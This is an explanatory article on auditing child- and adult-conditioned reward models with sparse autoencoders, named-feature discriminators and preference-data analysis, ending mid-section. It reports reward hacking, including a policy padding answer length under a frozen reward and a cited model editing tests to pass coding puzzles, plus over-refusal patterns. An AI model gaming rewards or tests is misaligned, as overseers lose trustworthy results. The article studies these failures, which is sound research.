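# Auditing a Language Model's Sparse Features to Check What an Audience-Conditioned Reward Has Learned

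## Rewards for different audiences and the features inside a model

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further against a reward, a number that rates each answer it writes. An audience-conditioned reward rates the same answer differently depending on who the answer is for. A feature audit checks what this training produced. An auditor examines properties of the answers, or patterns in the model's internal numbers, to find what the scores or the behaviour depend on. Auditors need this check because no one writes the distinction between audiences into the model by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

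Suppose someone asks a language model, "Can I clean the bath with bleach and vinegar together?" The answer is no for everybody, because the acid in vinegar makes bleach release chlorine gas. An adult can use a full answer, with this reason and advice to use one product at a time, rinse in between and keep a window open. An eight-year-old needs a short answer, such as "No, mixing them makes poisonous air. Leave the bottles alone and fetch a grown-up." A reward conditioned on the audience should rank the full answer higher for the adult and the short answer higher for the child.

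Existing models change their answers when they have information about their audience. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) put 500 questions of the kind children ask to 13 models in three versions: with no sign of a child, with wording that implied one, and with an instruction stating that the user was aged 7–11. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited a child. Wording that implied a child raised the average grade by 0.89 points over the unmarked version, and stating the age raised it by 1.67. Because the grades are for finished models' answers, they cannot be used to determine what in the training, or inside the model, made the difference.

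### How a reward trains a policy

Write $x$ for the question and $y$ for an answer. The language model that writes the answers is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives every possible answer a probability. A reward model is a second network, usually a language model with a new last layer, that takes in the question and an answer and returns one number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting such networks, writes the last step as

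$$r(x,y) = w_r^\top h(x,y) + b_r .$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers at the network's final layer after it has processed the whole text, $b_r$ is a constant, and $w_r$ is a fixed list of weights called the reward direction.

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. A person, or another model, marks answer $y^+$ as better than $y^-$, and training adjusts the network so that its scores make that choice likely under the Bradley–Terry model,

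$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty of strength $\beta$ usually keeps the policy close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the optimisation were perfect, the result would be

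$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so that each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

The reward can also depend on the audience $a$, written $r(x,y,a)$. In an invented example, the short answer scores 2.5 and the full answer 0.5 for the child, while for the adult the short answer scores 1.0 and the full answer 2.0. Changing only the audience from child to adult moves the short answer's lead from +2 to −1, and the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring it falls from 88% to 27%. This three-point change in the lead is the audience interaction. If the reward instead just added five points to every answer given to a child, average scores for children and adults would differ a great deal. But the five points would cancel in both the Bradley–Terry formula and the policy formula, so the child in the bath-cleaning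 example would get the same answer as before. Comparing average scores across audiences therefore doesn't measure the audience interaction.

### Three ways to condition a reward on an audience

The simplest way to condition a reward on the audience is to name the audience in the prompt. The reward model reads a line such as "the user is a child" along with the question, and it uses the same weights for every audience. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models of this general kind, includes a Bradley–Terry model that scores answers given the question and some context about the user, and a variant that adds a persona drawn from the user's earlier questions. With a label in the prompt, the network must combine the audience with properties of the answer before the last layer. This is because the final score is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, so if the word "child"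 only added the same fixed vector to $h$ for every answer, both bleach answers would gain the same number of points.

A developer can also fit a separate reward for each group. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everybody's comparisons, which tends to pick up the majority's preferences, then trains it further on the minority group's data alone to produce a reward model for that group. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) fits one small reward for children and another for adults, both over the same eight named features (properties of an answer that a person chose in advance, such as its length). A single policy receives the audience as part of its input. An auditor can see how the two rewards differ by comparing their coefficients.

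The remaining way is to describe the user by a vector. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a network infers a vector $z$ from a user's past comparisons and the reward becomes $r(x,y,z)$. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use a linear version that is easier to take apart:

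$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

The vector $e$ is the final-layer activation of a frozen reward model, the columns of $V$ are candidate reward directions, $\bar w$ holds the weights that all users share, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from those weights. Small choices in such a formula determine what the reward can express. For example, if weights cannot be negative and $V$ has a single column, no user can dislike what another likes. On synthetic users with planted, often opposite tastes, a model with these restrictions correctly predicted 51% of held-out comparisons, about chance, while one that allowed negative weights predicted 89%.

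A reward that can differ between audiences will not necessarily learn to do so. Eldagla and colleagues trained a reward with a term $\delta_u$ for each user on Community Alignment, a dataset of real preferences from five countries. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their users are individuals rather than age groups, and preferences may well differ more sharply between children and adults. They also note that their method could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.

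### Directions and mixed neurons

Each layer of a network turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, its activations. Nadaf and Eldagla et al. study the same Skywork reward model, in which the list has 4,096 entries at each of 32 layers. Each list is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and the inner product of an activation with the arrow measures how far the activation extends along it. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, so it is also a direction, along one of the axes.

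Much interpretability work assumes that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

For the bleach question, the sum might include a direction for cleaning products, one for warnings and one for text addressed to a child. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys superposition, the condition of having more features than dimensions. The directions must then overlap, so a reading along one also picks up some of the others.

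An example with a single coordinate shows how a network could do this with little loss. Let the coordinate hold $h = f_1 - f_2$, where $f_1$ is positive for text addressed to a child, $f_2$ is positive for text in French, and both are nearly always zero. A positive $h$ then almost certainly means that the text addresses a child, and a negative $h$ that it is in French. If the features are rare enough, a decoder that cuts off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, whereas the best purely linear decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained. Someone inspecting the neuron alone would call it polysemantic because it responds both to text for children and to French. Shi and colleagues note that single neurons also mix concepts without crowding if the feature directions are at right angles to one another but tilted away from the axes.

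Researchers disagree about how much individual neurons mix concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description of its computation as the learned features meant to improve on them. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further, in passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one open model have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. If that is right, an auditor could often work with neurons directly, but the method below is still the usual one.

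### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder, a rule that forces most outputs to zero, and a decoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder computes one number for each dictionary entry. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving number $z_i$ by its own column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights to make the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ small over a large body of text, while the language model itself stays frozen. An older design, which *SAGE* (2025) sets out, replaces TopK with a function that cuts off negative values and adds a penalty to the error:

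$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and usually worsens the reconstruction. The autoencoder that Eldagla and colleagues used has 16,384 entries, four times the width of the activation, and keeps 256 of them.

Each entry is a sparse feature with strength $z_i$ on a given text and direction $d_i$. The training uses no labels for child or adult audiences, so a feature for a child audience will appear only if it helps to reconstruct the activations. An auditor would therefore want plenty of text for both audiences in the training set.

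For a reward model the dictionary connects directly to the score. Replacing $h$ in Nadaf's formula by its reconstruction gives

$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w_r^\top d_i) + w_r^\top b_{\text{dec}} + b_r .$$

The product $w_r^\top d_i$ is the feature's reward alignment, the number of points the score gains per unit of the feature. The approximation leaves out $w_r^\top(h - \hat h)$, so a reconstruction error that is small overall can still matter if it lies along the reward direction.

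After training, the features have index numbers but no names. To describe a feature, a researcher can collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share, or add its direction to the model's activations and watch how the output changes. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes both methods. Language models now do much of this labelling. Researchers can then test a description, such as "text addressed to a young child", by checking whether it predicts where the feature will be active on new text. Passing this test shows that the description fits the feature's activity, but the network may not use the feature for anything.

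### What an auditor can inspect and what to ask

An audit can start from the training data, the reward or the policy, and findings about one may not hold for another. The data contain the comparisons or example answers for each audience, and they limit what training could pick up. Eldagla and colleagues report that code released with an earlier method, LoRe, wrote each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a programmer's list, with brackets and quotation marks. The resulting reward was right on about 98% of held-out comparisons because those had the brackets too. When both answers were formatted alike, accuracy fell to about 59%. An auditor who read the formatted text would have spotted the brackets immediately.

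Auditing the reward means finding what raises and lowers the score, and so what training will encourage. The policy may not have learned all of that, and it has no reward direction to project onto because it produces words. One option for auditing the policy is a crosscoder, a single sparse autoencoder trained on both the original model and the trained one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) develops a crosscoder of this kind. No published study appears to have used a sparse autoencoder to audit a reward conditioned on a child or adult audience, so most of these tools come from work on ordinary reward models and policies.

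Whichever of these the auditor examines, there are four questions to ask, each harder to answer yes than the one before:

1. Can an auditor read the audience from the model?
2. Does the reward's preference between two answers depend on the audience?
3. Does the policy's behaviour depend on the audience through the feature that the auditor found?
4. Does the evidence reveal the learned objective, meaning what the policy in fact pursues?

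A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can identify the audience even if the audience has no effect on the reward. When the prompt contains the word "child", the probe may succeed just by detecting that word. The word may still have no effect on the reward, or it may add the same five points to every answer, leaving their ranking unchanged.

The auditor tests the reward's preference by keeping the two bleach answers fixed, swapping the audience label and measuring how much the lead in reward changes. This measures only the reward. Even if the change is large, the policy may have learned little from it if the penalty $\beta$ was large or if the policy rarely wrote the short answer during training.

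A model's answer can also suit the audience because the model is reacting to an alarming word in the request. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, added the line "User feature: user is a teen." to every request they sent to six models. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to requests about drugs, alcohol or sex, but 80% of its answers to innocent requests for films and series were unsuitable, often because it recommended titles rated for adults. Changing one word, so that the user asked for an "explicit" or "naughty" film, cut the rate of unsuitable answers in five of the six models, by as much as 57 percentage points, mostly because the models refused more often. In the sixth, Gemini-3-Flash, the rate rose. The new word changes the request, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the drop may be a reasonable response to a more serious question. Still,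 all the models were told the user's age, and most reacted strongly to the alarming word. A model could likewise answer a child's question about bleach carefully more because of the word "bleach" than because the user is a child. To separate the two causes, the auditor has to change the model's audience feature, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose it does, and switching the feature off makes the policy give the child the full answer. That is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the feature, but it fits at least two objectives. The policy may be steering young readers away from harm, or it may have learned that short sentences and "ask a grown-up" earn points whenever the label is "child". Both objectives produce the same words on the bath question. They would produce different answers for a child who is alone in the house and already coughing from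 the fumes, because that child needs to get out into fresh air and call for help. If the training questions included no such case, the reward never favoured one objective over the other.

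## A reward for adults and children built on eight named features

An audience-conditioned reward is easiest to audit when it uses a few named features, as in the child and adult rewards that Wiliński and colleagues built with their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). Because the coefficients are public, an auditor can use algebra to work out what raises or lowers each reward, without first discovering features inside a network.

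### From example answers to a reward

PARED starts from demonstrations, which are example answers for the policy to learn from, so nobody has to compare pairs of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 of them, half for adults and half for children, in reply to conversations from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its instructions for adults were to help wherever it safely could, and even to answer questions about getting round parental controls. For children, defined as about 9 to 13 years old, it was to refuse anything slightly controversial and send the child to a trusted adult. The demonstrations therefore reflect what the prompt's writers thought suitable for a child and, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge, were not written by human experts.

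Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Turn every answer into a list $z$ of eight numbers. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, scores its helpfulness $h$ and harmlessness $s$ from 1 to 10, and dividing by 10 puts both on a scale up to 1. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, supplies the proportions $q_1,\dots,q_5$ of five topics. The last number is the length $\ell$.
2. For each audience, fit a classifier that separates the demonstrations from the policy's own answers using only $z$. This classifier is the discriminator, $D_a$.
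3. Give the policy a question and a code for the audience, let it write several answers, and pay each one $\log D_a(z)$.
4. Make the better-paid answers more probable, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.
5. Refit both discriminators on the original data and the policy's recent answers, giving half the weight to each, and return to step 3.

The discriminator is a logistic regression:

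$$D_a(z) = \sigma\big(w_a^\top P_2(z) + b_a\big), \qquad r(x,y,a) = \log D_a(z).$$

$P_2(z)$ contains the eight features, their eight squares and the 28 products of two different features, so each audience has 44 coefficients and a constant. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the logit. A high logit means the answer looks more like a demonstration than the policy's output.

An idealised discriminator with unlimited flexibility would converge to

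$$D^\star(z) = \frac{q_\mu(z)}{q_\mu(z) + q_\pi(z)},$$

where $q_\mu$ and $q_\pi$ are the distributions of the eight numbers among demonstrations and policy answers. The policy earns more by moving towards values of $z$ that are commoner among the demonstrations, until the two distributions coincide and $D^\star$ is one half everywhere. This is feature-distribution matching. The quadratic discriminator in PARED is less demanding. With equal weight on both groups, it finds nothing to separate once the averages of all 44 terms agree, so it can push the policy to match the means, spreads and correlations of the features but nothing finer. Keeping the original data in the refit also leaves the reward a slope away from the starting policy's habits, even late in training.

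No feature in the list directly measures reading level. GPT-5.1's instructions for children asked for simple words and little jargon, but the helpfulness scorer is prompted to ignore tone, and the harmlessness scorer rates only risk. The topic proportions may reflect some of the vocabulary, but otherwise the reward cannot distinguish an explanation that a ten-year-old can follow from an equally long and safe one written in a chemist's terms.

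### The length shortcut

Length is the one feature that the policy can change freely without improving the answer. To test whether this would happen, Wiliński and colleagues ran the training without step 5, which left the discriminators unchanged after the first fit. The policy's mean answer length grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, whereas with refitting it ended at about 648.

They also tracked the discriminator's AUC on held-out questions, the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen policy answer. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't separate the two. In the frozen run the AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's answers outscored the demonstrations in about 92% of pairs. With refitting it was about 0.54. A language model judge preferred the frozen run's answers to the original model's in 58.1% of decided comparisons, and the refitted run's in 85.8%.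 Fine-tuning on the demonstrations had reached 79.0%, so optimising the frozen reward undid much of what the policy had learned by imitation.

Refitting works because it gives the discriminator new evidence. Once the policy's answers are longer than the demonstrations, the discriminator can use length to tell the two apart, and the next fit lowers the reward for length. The discriminator can only penalise a habit after it appears in the policy's answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe a similar delay in *Right in the Right Way*. They gave a model coding puzzles in which it could cheat by editing the tests, and retrained a discriminator alongside it. Cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

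In the same study, Damani and colleagues used the penalty for moving away from the starting model without a discriminator, and the model cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength they tried. The study suggests that the penalty does little against shortcuts because it compares the models token by token, and a cheating solution can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one. An overlong answer could likewise consist of sentences that are probable under the starting model.

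Damani and colleagues also found that a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories rose and fell during training. When they replaced each story with a short description of its plot, style and tone, training became steadier and the reward increased. A reward can therefore come to depend on length even if nobody lists length as a feature. Listing it, as PARED does, at least gives the auditor a coefficient to check.

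The first version of the PARED study dealt with the problem by removing length from the reward, after a test discriminator built on length and topics produced scores that correlated with length at 0.92 to 0.98. The latest version restores length and relies on refitting the discriminator. Without length, policies that started from the fine-tuned model won almost as often with a frozen discriminator (83.7% of comparisons) as with a refitted one (84.6%). With length, the figures were 58.1% and 85.8%. Other settings may have changed between the versions, but the contrast suggests that including length is what made freezing harmful.

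### What a longer answer earns

Reading the coefficients takes some care, because length appears in several of the 44 terms. The effect of a little extra length on the logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial \ell} = w_\ell + 2w_{\ell\ell}\,\ell + w_{\ell h}\,h + w_{\ell s}\,s + \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_{\ell k}\,q_k .$$

The first term, $w_\ell$, is the published coefficient for "length", and it is larger for children. But the adult reward can still give length more weight once the square and the interactions with helpfulness and harmlessness are added. For a helpful and safe answer of moderate length, with $h = 0.8$, $s = 0.9$ and $\ell = 0.3$ on the reward's own scale, the total is about 5.2 for adults and 4.6 for children, leaving out the topics for now.

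Whether length has a higher effect on the adult or the child reward depends on how helpful the answer is. With $s$ and $\ell$ unchanged, the adult effect is 0.6 higher at $h = 0.8$, the two are equal at $h \approx 0.56$, and the child effect is higher below that. The adult coefficient $w_{\ell h}$ therefore exceeds the child's by about 2.5. At $h = 0.2$, the effect per unit of length is about 0.9 higher for the child reward.

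A helpfulness of 0.2 is typical of a refusal, because the scorer's prompt caps any answer that refuses or redirects at 2 out of 10, however kind it is. By this calculation, long refusals score higher under the child reward, and long answers that do what the user asked score higher under the adult reward. The coefficient behind this difference probably comes from style advice in the prompt used for the demonstrations. GPT-5.1 was instructed to be "concise but not terse" with adults, but with children to explain thoroughly, say that it was refusing for their safety and suggest a trusted adult. A refusal that does all this will be fairly long.

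The policy's reward is $\log D$ rather than the logit, so the size of these effects depends on $D$. The slope of $\log D$ is the slope of the logit multiplied by $1 - D$. For an answer with $D = 0.5$, the effects of 5.2 and 4.6 become 2.6 and 2.3. At $D = 0.9$ they shrink to 0.52 and 0.46, because the reward can't rise much further for an answer that already resembles a demonstration. Using $\log D$ never changes which of two answers scores higher, but it changes the margin. If two answers have logits of 2 and 1, their rewards differ by 0.19. If both logits were five points lower, the rewards would differ by 0.97. A constant bonus to the logit therefore doesn't cancel out of PARED's reward as neatly as a constant bonus to the reward itself would.

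The topic interactions could reverse the comparison between 5.2 and 4.6. In the first version's test discriminator, the largest coefficient for each audience was on the product of length and a topic, with a different topic for each audience. It was 3.41 for adults and 3.45 for children. Those values don't apply here because that discriminator lacked the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but terms of that size would outweigh a gap of 0.6.

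Quoting $w_\ell$ alone is also misleading because the five topic proportions always add up to one, so $\ell q_1 + \dots + \ell q_5 = \ell$. Adding any number to $w_\ell$ and subtracting it from all five length–topic coefficients leaves every score unchanged. Only the penalty that keeps coefficients small determines how the effect is divided between those terms, so an auditor should report the whole derivative, averaged over real answers with their real topic proportions. The discriminators are also refitted throughout training, so a single table of coefficients describes one moment. To learn what the policy was rewarded for overall, the auditor would need the coefficients from each refit and the answers the policy was writing at the time.

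### Whether the score needs the audience

The rewards for adults and children could have different coefficients and still favor the same answers, because correlated features allow quite different sets of coefficients to produce nearly the same scores. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a discriminator for each audience to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. On held-out questions, the AUC was 0.833 for adults, 0.910 for children, and 0.875 for the two combined. As a control, they also fitted a single discriminator to all the data without audience labels, and it reached 0.873.

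So the audience barely helps distinguish demonstrations from the other model's answers, which isn't surprising if most of the difference lies in which model wrote the text. In the first version's control, where only the demonstration prompt differed between the two sets of answers, the AUC was just 0.616.

Adding audience labels may barely raise the AUC even when the rewards for children and adults rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose the invented scores for the two bleach answers in the previous section are logits, so that the short answer gets 2.5 and the full one 0.5 for the child, against 1.0 and 2.0 for the adult. Suppose also that the policy's answers all score around −2 under either reward. Both rewards then separate the bleach answers from the policy's perfectly. A discriminator without labels might give each bleach answer its average score, 1.75 for the short one and 1.25 for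 the full one, and would separate them just as well. But it would score the short answer higher for everybody, which is wrong for the adult. The AUC doesn't detect this error because it compares demonstrations with policy answers, not two good answers with each other.

The direct test is to score the same answers under both rewards. PARED makes this unusually clean, because the features themselves don't depend on the audience. The published prompts for the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers contain the conversation and the answer to be scored, and name no audience. Topics and length come from the answer alone. An answer to a given question therefore has the same eight numbers whoever it is for, and the audience can enter only through the coefficients. For two answers with features $z_1$ and $z_2$, the audience interaction on the logit scale is

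$$(w_{\text{child}} - w_{\text{adult}})^\top\big(P_2(z_1) - P_2(z_2)\big).$$

The bleach scores give 3, as before. An auditor could compute this for thousands of pairs without training anything.

One of the two established ways to summarise such a comparison uses only rankings. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the correlations were positive, but they varied a good deal, even though most of the models came from the top twenty of the same leaderboard. Two models from the same developer had different top tokens, "love" for one and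 "freedom" for the other. Rewards with similar benchmark results were therefore not interchangeable, and rewards with similar AUCs may not be either.

For PARED, suppose a third answer to the bleach question is a bare refusal, with a logit of 1.0 for the child and −1.0 for the adult. Both rewards rank the short answer above the refusal. They disagree on the other two pairs, short versus full and full versus refusal, so $\tau = (1 - 2)/3 \approx -0.33$.

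The other way uses the size of the scores as well. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a distance called EPIC that compares two rewards without training a policy on either. It first removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect the best policy, then takes the correlation $\rho$ between what remains over a chosen set of cases and reports

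$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

Rewards that agree perfectly have distance 0, and exact opposites have distance 1. EPIC's first step generally involves sequences of states and actions, but when the policy answers one question with one whole text, we only need to subtract the average score of the answers to that question from each answer's score. Without the subtraction, the child and adult rewards could correlate strongly just because both score answers to arithmetic questions above answers to questions about weapons.

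Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much the best policy for one reward can lose when judged by the other, provided that the chosen cases cover what those policies would do, but a large distance does not guarantee any loss. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later measures of this kind from *STARC* (2023) give both upper and lower bounds on the loss. EPIC also ignores the scale of a reward, which is harmless for a policy that only maximises reward. Scale matters in PARED, however, because the policy is also penalised for moving away from the starting model. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so an auditor should report the spread of the scores alongside the correlation.

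The choice of answers to score matters a lot, and Wiliński and colleagues already have a suitable pool. To test the reward without any training, they had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each held-out question, using prompts that ranged from plain and useful to gentle or protective. They then compared the highest-scoring answer with another picked at random. The highest-scoring answer won 62.7% of decided comparisons for children and 54.1% for adults, though the 95% interval for adults, 48.8% to 59.3%, includes an even split. They suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to make much difference. Scoring each question's 16 answers with both rewards would show how often the winner differs between adults and children, and whether protective answers tend to score highest under the child reward. GPT-5.1's adult and child demonstrations should be scored too, since they are the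 clearest examples of the contrast that the reward was meant to learn.

Even two rewards for the same audience would disagree somewhat, because each is fitted to a limited sample. Fitting the adult reward twice, on separate halves of the adult demonstrations, and doing the same for children gives a sensible baseline for this disagreement. Disagreement between the adult and child rewards is evidence that the audience matters only if it exceeds that baseline.

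### Results for each audience

The trained policies were versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their answers with the original model's on 400 held-out questions per audience. Its prompt specified the audience and asked for helpful detail for adults and "safer, more conservative, age-appropriate behavior" for children. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties, which the win rates exclude.

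| Training, with 4,000 demonstrations | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Plain reward, from the original model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| PARED, from the original model | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Plain reward, after fine-tuning | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

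The plain reward in the table is the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy to prefer each demonstration to one of its own saved answers, with no separate reward. PARED after fine-tuning did best for both audiences. Its lead over DPO is modest, with 95% intervals of 83.0% to 88.2% for PARED and 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO. These intervals account for chance in the test questions, but not for variation from repeating the training or using another judge.

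Among policies that started from the original model, the plain reward did as well as PARED for adults and for children, although it contains no audience. Beating the original model for both audiences therefore doesn't show that a reward distinguishes between them. After fine-tuning, PARED beat the plain reward by about 12 points for each audience. As Wiliński and colleagues argue, this favours learning what the demonstrations look like over simply maximising the two scores, but a single PARED reward for everybody might have done the same. Training a policy on the label-free discriminator would test that. It would also help to have the judge compare the PARED policy's adult and child answers to the same question and choose the better one for each audience.

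PARED from the original model did slightly better than fine-tuning for adults, 75.3% to 71.9%, but trailed it by 17 points for children. One plausible explanation is the missing reading-level feature, because a policy that imitates whole demonstrations can pick up simple wording and a friendly tone, which PARED's reward barely measures.

With only 500 demonstrations, PARED helped adults more when it started from the original model (win rates of 68.2% for adults and 60.8% for children), but helped children more when applied after fine-tuning (57.8% and 72.8%). Results were weaker when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the 4,000-demonstration experiment with a second model, Gemma 3-4B. Fine-tuning alone performed about as well as the original model, with a win rate of 50.1%. PARED raised this to 61.8%, mostly by improving results for children, so the evidence that the method helps adults comes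 mainly from Qwen.

### Eight inputs and a whole policy

The audit can cover all of the reward's inputs. For a given audience, two answers with the same eight numbers get the same score, whatever else differs between them, and the 44 coefficients determine exactly how the numbers combine. But the features' names don't fully explain what they measure. Helpfulness is whatever Gemma-3-27B marks highly under its rubric, and explaining those marks fully would require auditing Gemma. The topics are word clusters that an algorithm found, so someone has to read each cluster's most typical words to know what it is about.

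The policy is a network with three billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, its prompt described the audience only as "Population: A" for adults or "Population: B" for children, so it had to learn what the letters meant from training. It may have associated B with children and used what it had already learned about them. Or it may have learned to give more and longer refusals for B without associating B with children at all. The reward's coefficients are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred.

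One published example shows how hard it is to choose between such readings. In a held-out conversation, a user in the child condition asks how to use a pipe as a weapon and then how to use an animal. The original model objects to using animals but suggests ways to fight with the pipe. The fine-tuned policy refuses and sends the child to a trusted adult. After PARED, the policy also suggests physical activity to let off steam, writing about the problem and learning self-defence safely. These are good suggestions for an angry child. They also make the refusal longer and add the kind of alternatives that earn a 9 or 10 under the harmlessness rubric. They don't lower the helpfulness score, which is already capped at 2 for the refusal.

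The eight named features are not a sparse dictionary either. Every answer has a length, a helpfulness score and a mix of topics, so the features aren't sparse. More importantly, a sparse autoencoder can reveal something that nobody thought to look for, which PARED's list can't do. In the weapons conversation, for example, both trained policies open with the same sentence about being glad that the child asked first. They probably learned this opening from GPT-5.1's demonstrations during fine-tuning. None of the eight features was designed to register it, so an auditor who studied only the reward would have no reason to expect it.

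## Finding group differences in the preference data

A habit like that opening sentence may already be visible in the training data, where an auditor can look for it before anyone trains a reward. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) presents a way to do this for data in which a person has chosen the better of two answers. A sparse autoencoder finds how paired answers tend to differ, a language model describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates which differences predict people's choices. Nobody appears to have applied the method to child and adult audiences, but the paper does use it to compare groups of annotators, the people who make the choices.

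### What a comparison can measure

A dataset's measurable preferences are the properties on which the two answers in a pair differ, and its expressed preferences are the properties that predict which answer people chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the answers, so an auditor can find them before anyone has made a choice.

A reward model cannot learn a preference about a property that never differs within a pair. Suppose a reward gives $\beta$ points per unit of some property, and the first answer has $z$ more units than the second. The property then adds $\beta z$ to the difference in reward between them. If $z$ is zero in every pair, the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choices is the same whether $\beta$ is 5 or −5, so the data give no basis for favouring either value. For example, if a model writes two adult-style answers to every question a child asks, annotators can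 only pick the better adult-style answer. Their choices cannot show that a short answer would have been better than both. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes more generally that no training method can recover options that nobody was offered.

Detecting an audience interaction requires the property to vary within the pairs for both audiences. If only the children's pairs compare a short answer with a full one, the data show which suits a child but not whether an adult would choose differently.

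How developers generate the answers strongly affects how those answers differ. Two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and those differ more in content, such as whether they bring up social justice. A developer who wants a reward to learn about reading level should therefore ask for answers at several reading levels, since sampling the same model twice may not produce them.

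### From pairs of answers to named differences

The method starts with text embeddings. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives

$$e_\Delta = e(y_A) - e(y_B),$$

in which much of what the answers have in common cancels. Both bleach answers warn of a poisonous gas, for instance, so most of what remains should concern length, wording and the advice to fetch a grown-up.

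Movva and colleagues train a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. Each autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active on an average pair. Unlike those in most sparse autoencoders, the features can be negative. A positive value means that answer A has more of the property, a negative value means that B has more, and zero means that the feature doesn't distinguish them. On Community Alignment, going from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct, describable ones from 24 to 72. Averaged over all the datasets, however, using more features did not predict choices any better, so they settled on 32. An auditor looking for a rare difference, such as wording meant for a child, might still prefer a larger autoencoder.

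GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs on which the feature is strongly active and describing what distinguishes the answers. A second model then reads 300 other pairs and judges from the description alone which answer has more of the property. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if this correlation is statistically significant, and on average about 20 of the 32 pass. The average fidelity is just 0.33, so the descriptions are rough, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading the examples as well. One feature in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that supplied PARED's conversations, is described as "explicitly mentions children". This description fits answers about children, whether or not they are written for children.

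The last step is a logistic regression on the choices:

$$P(y_A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta).$$

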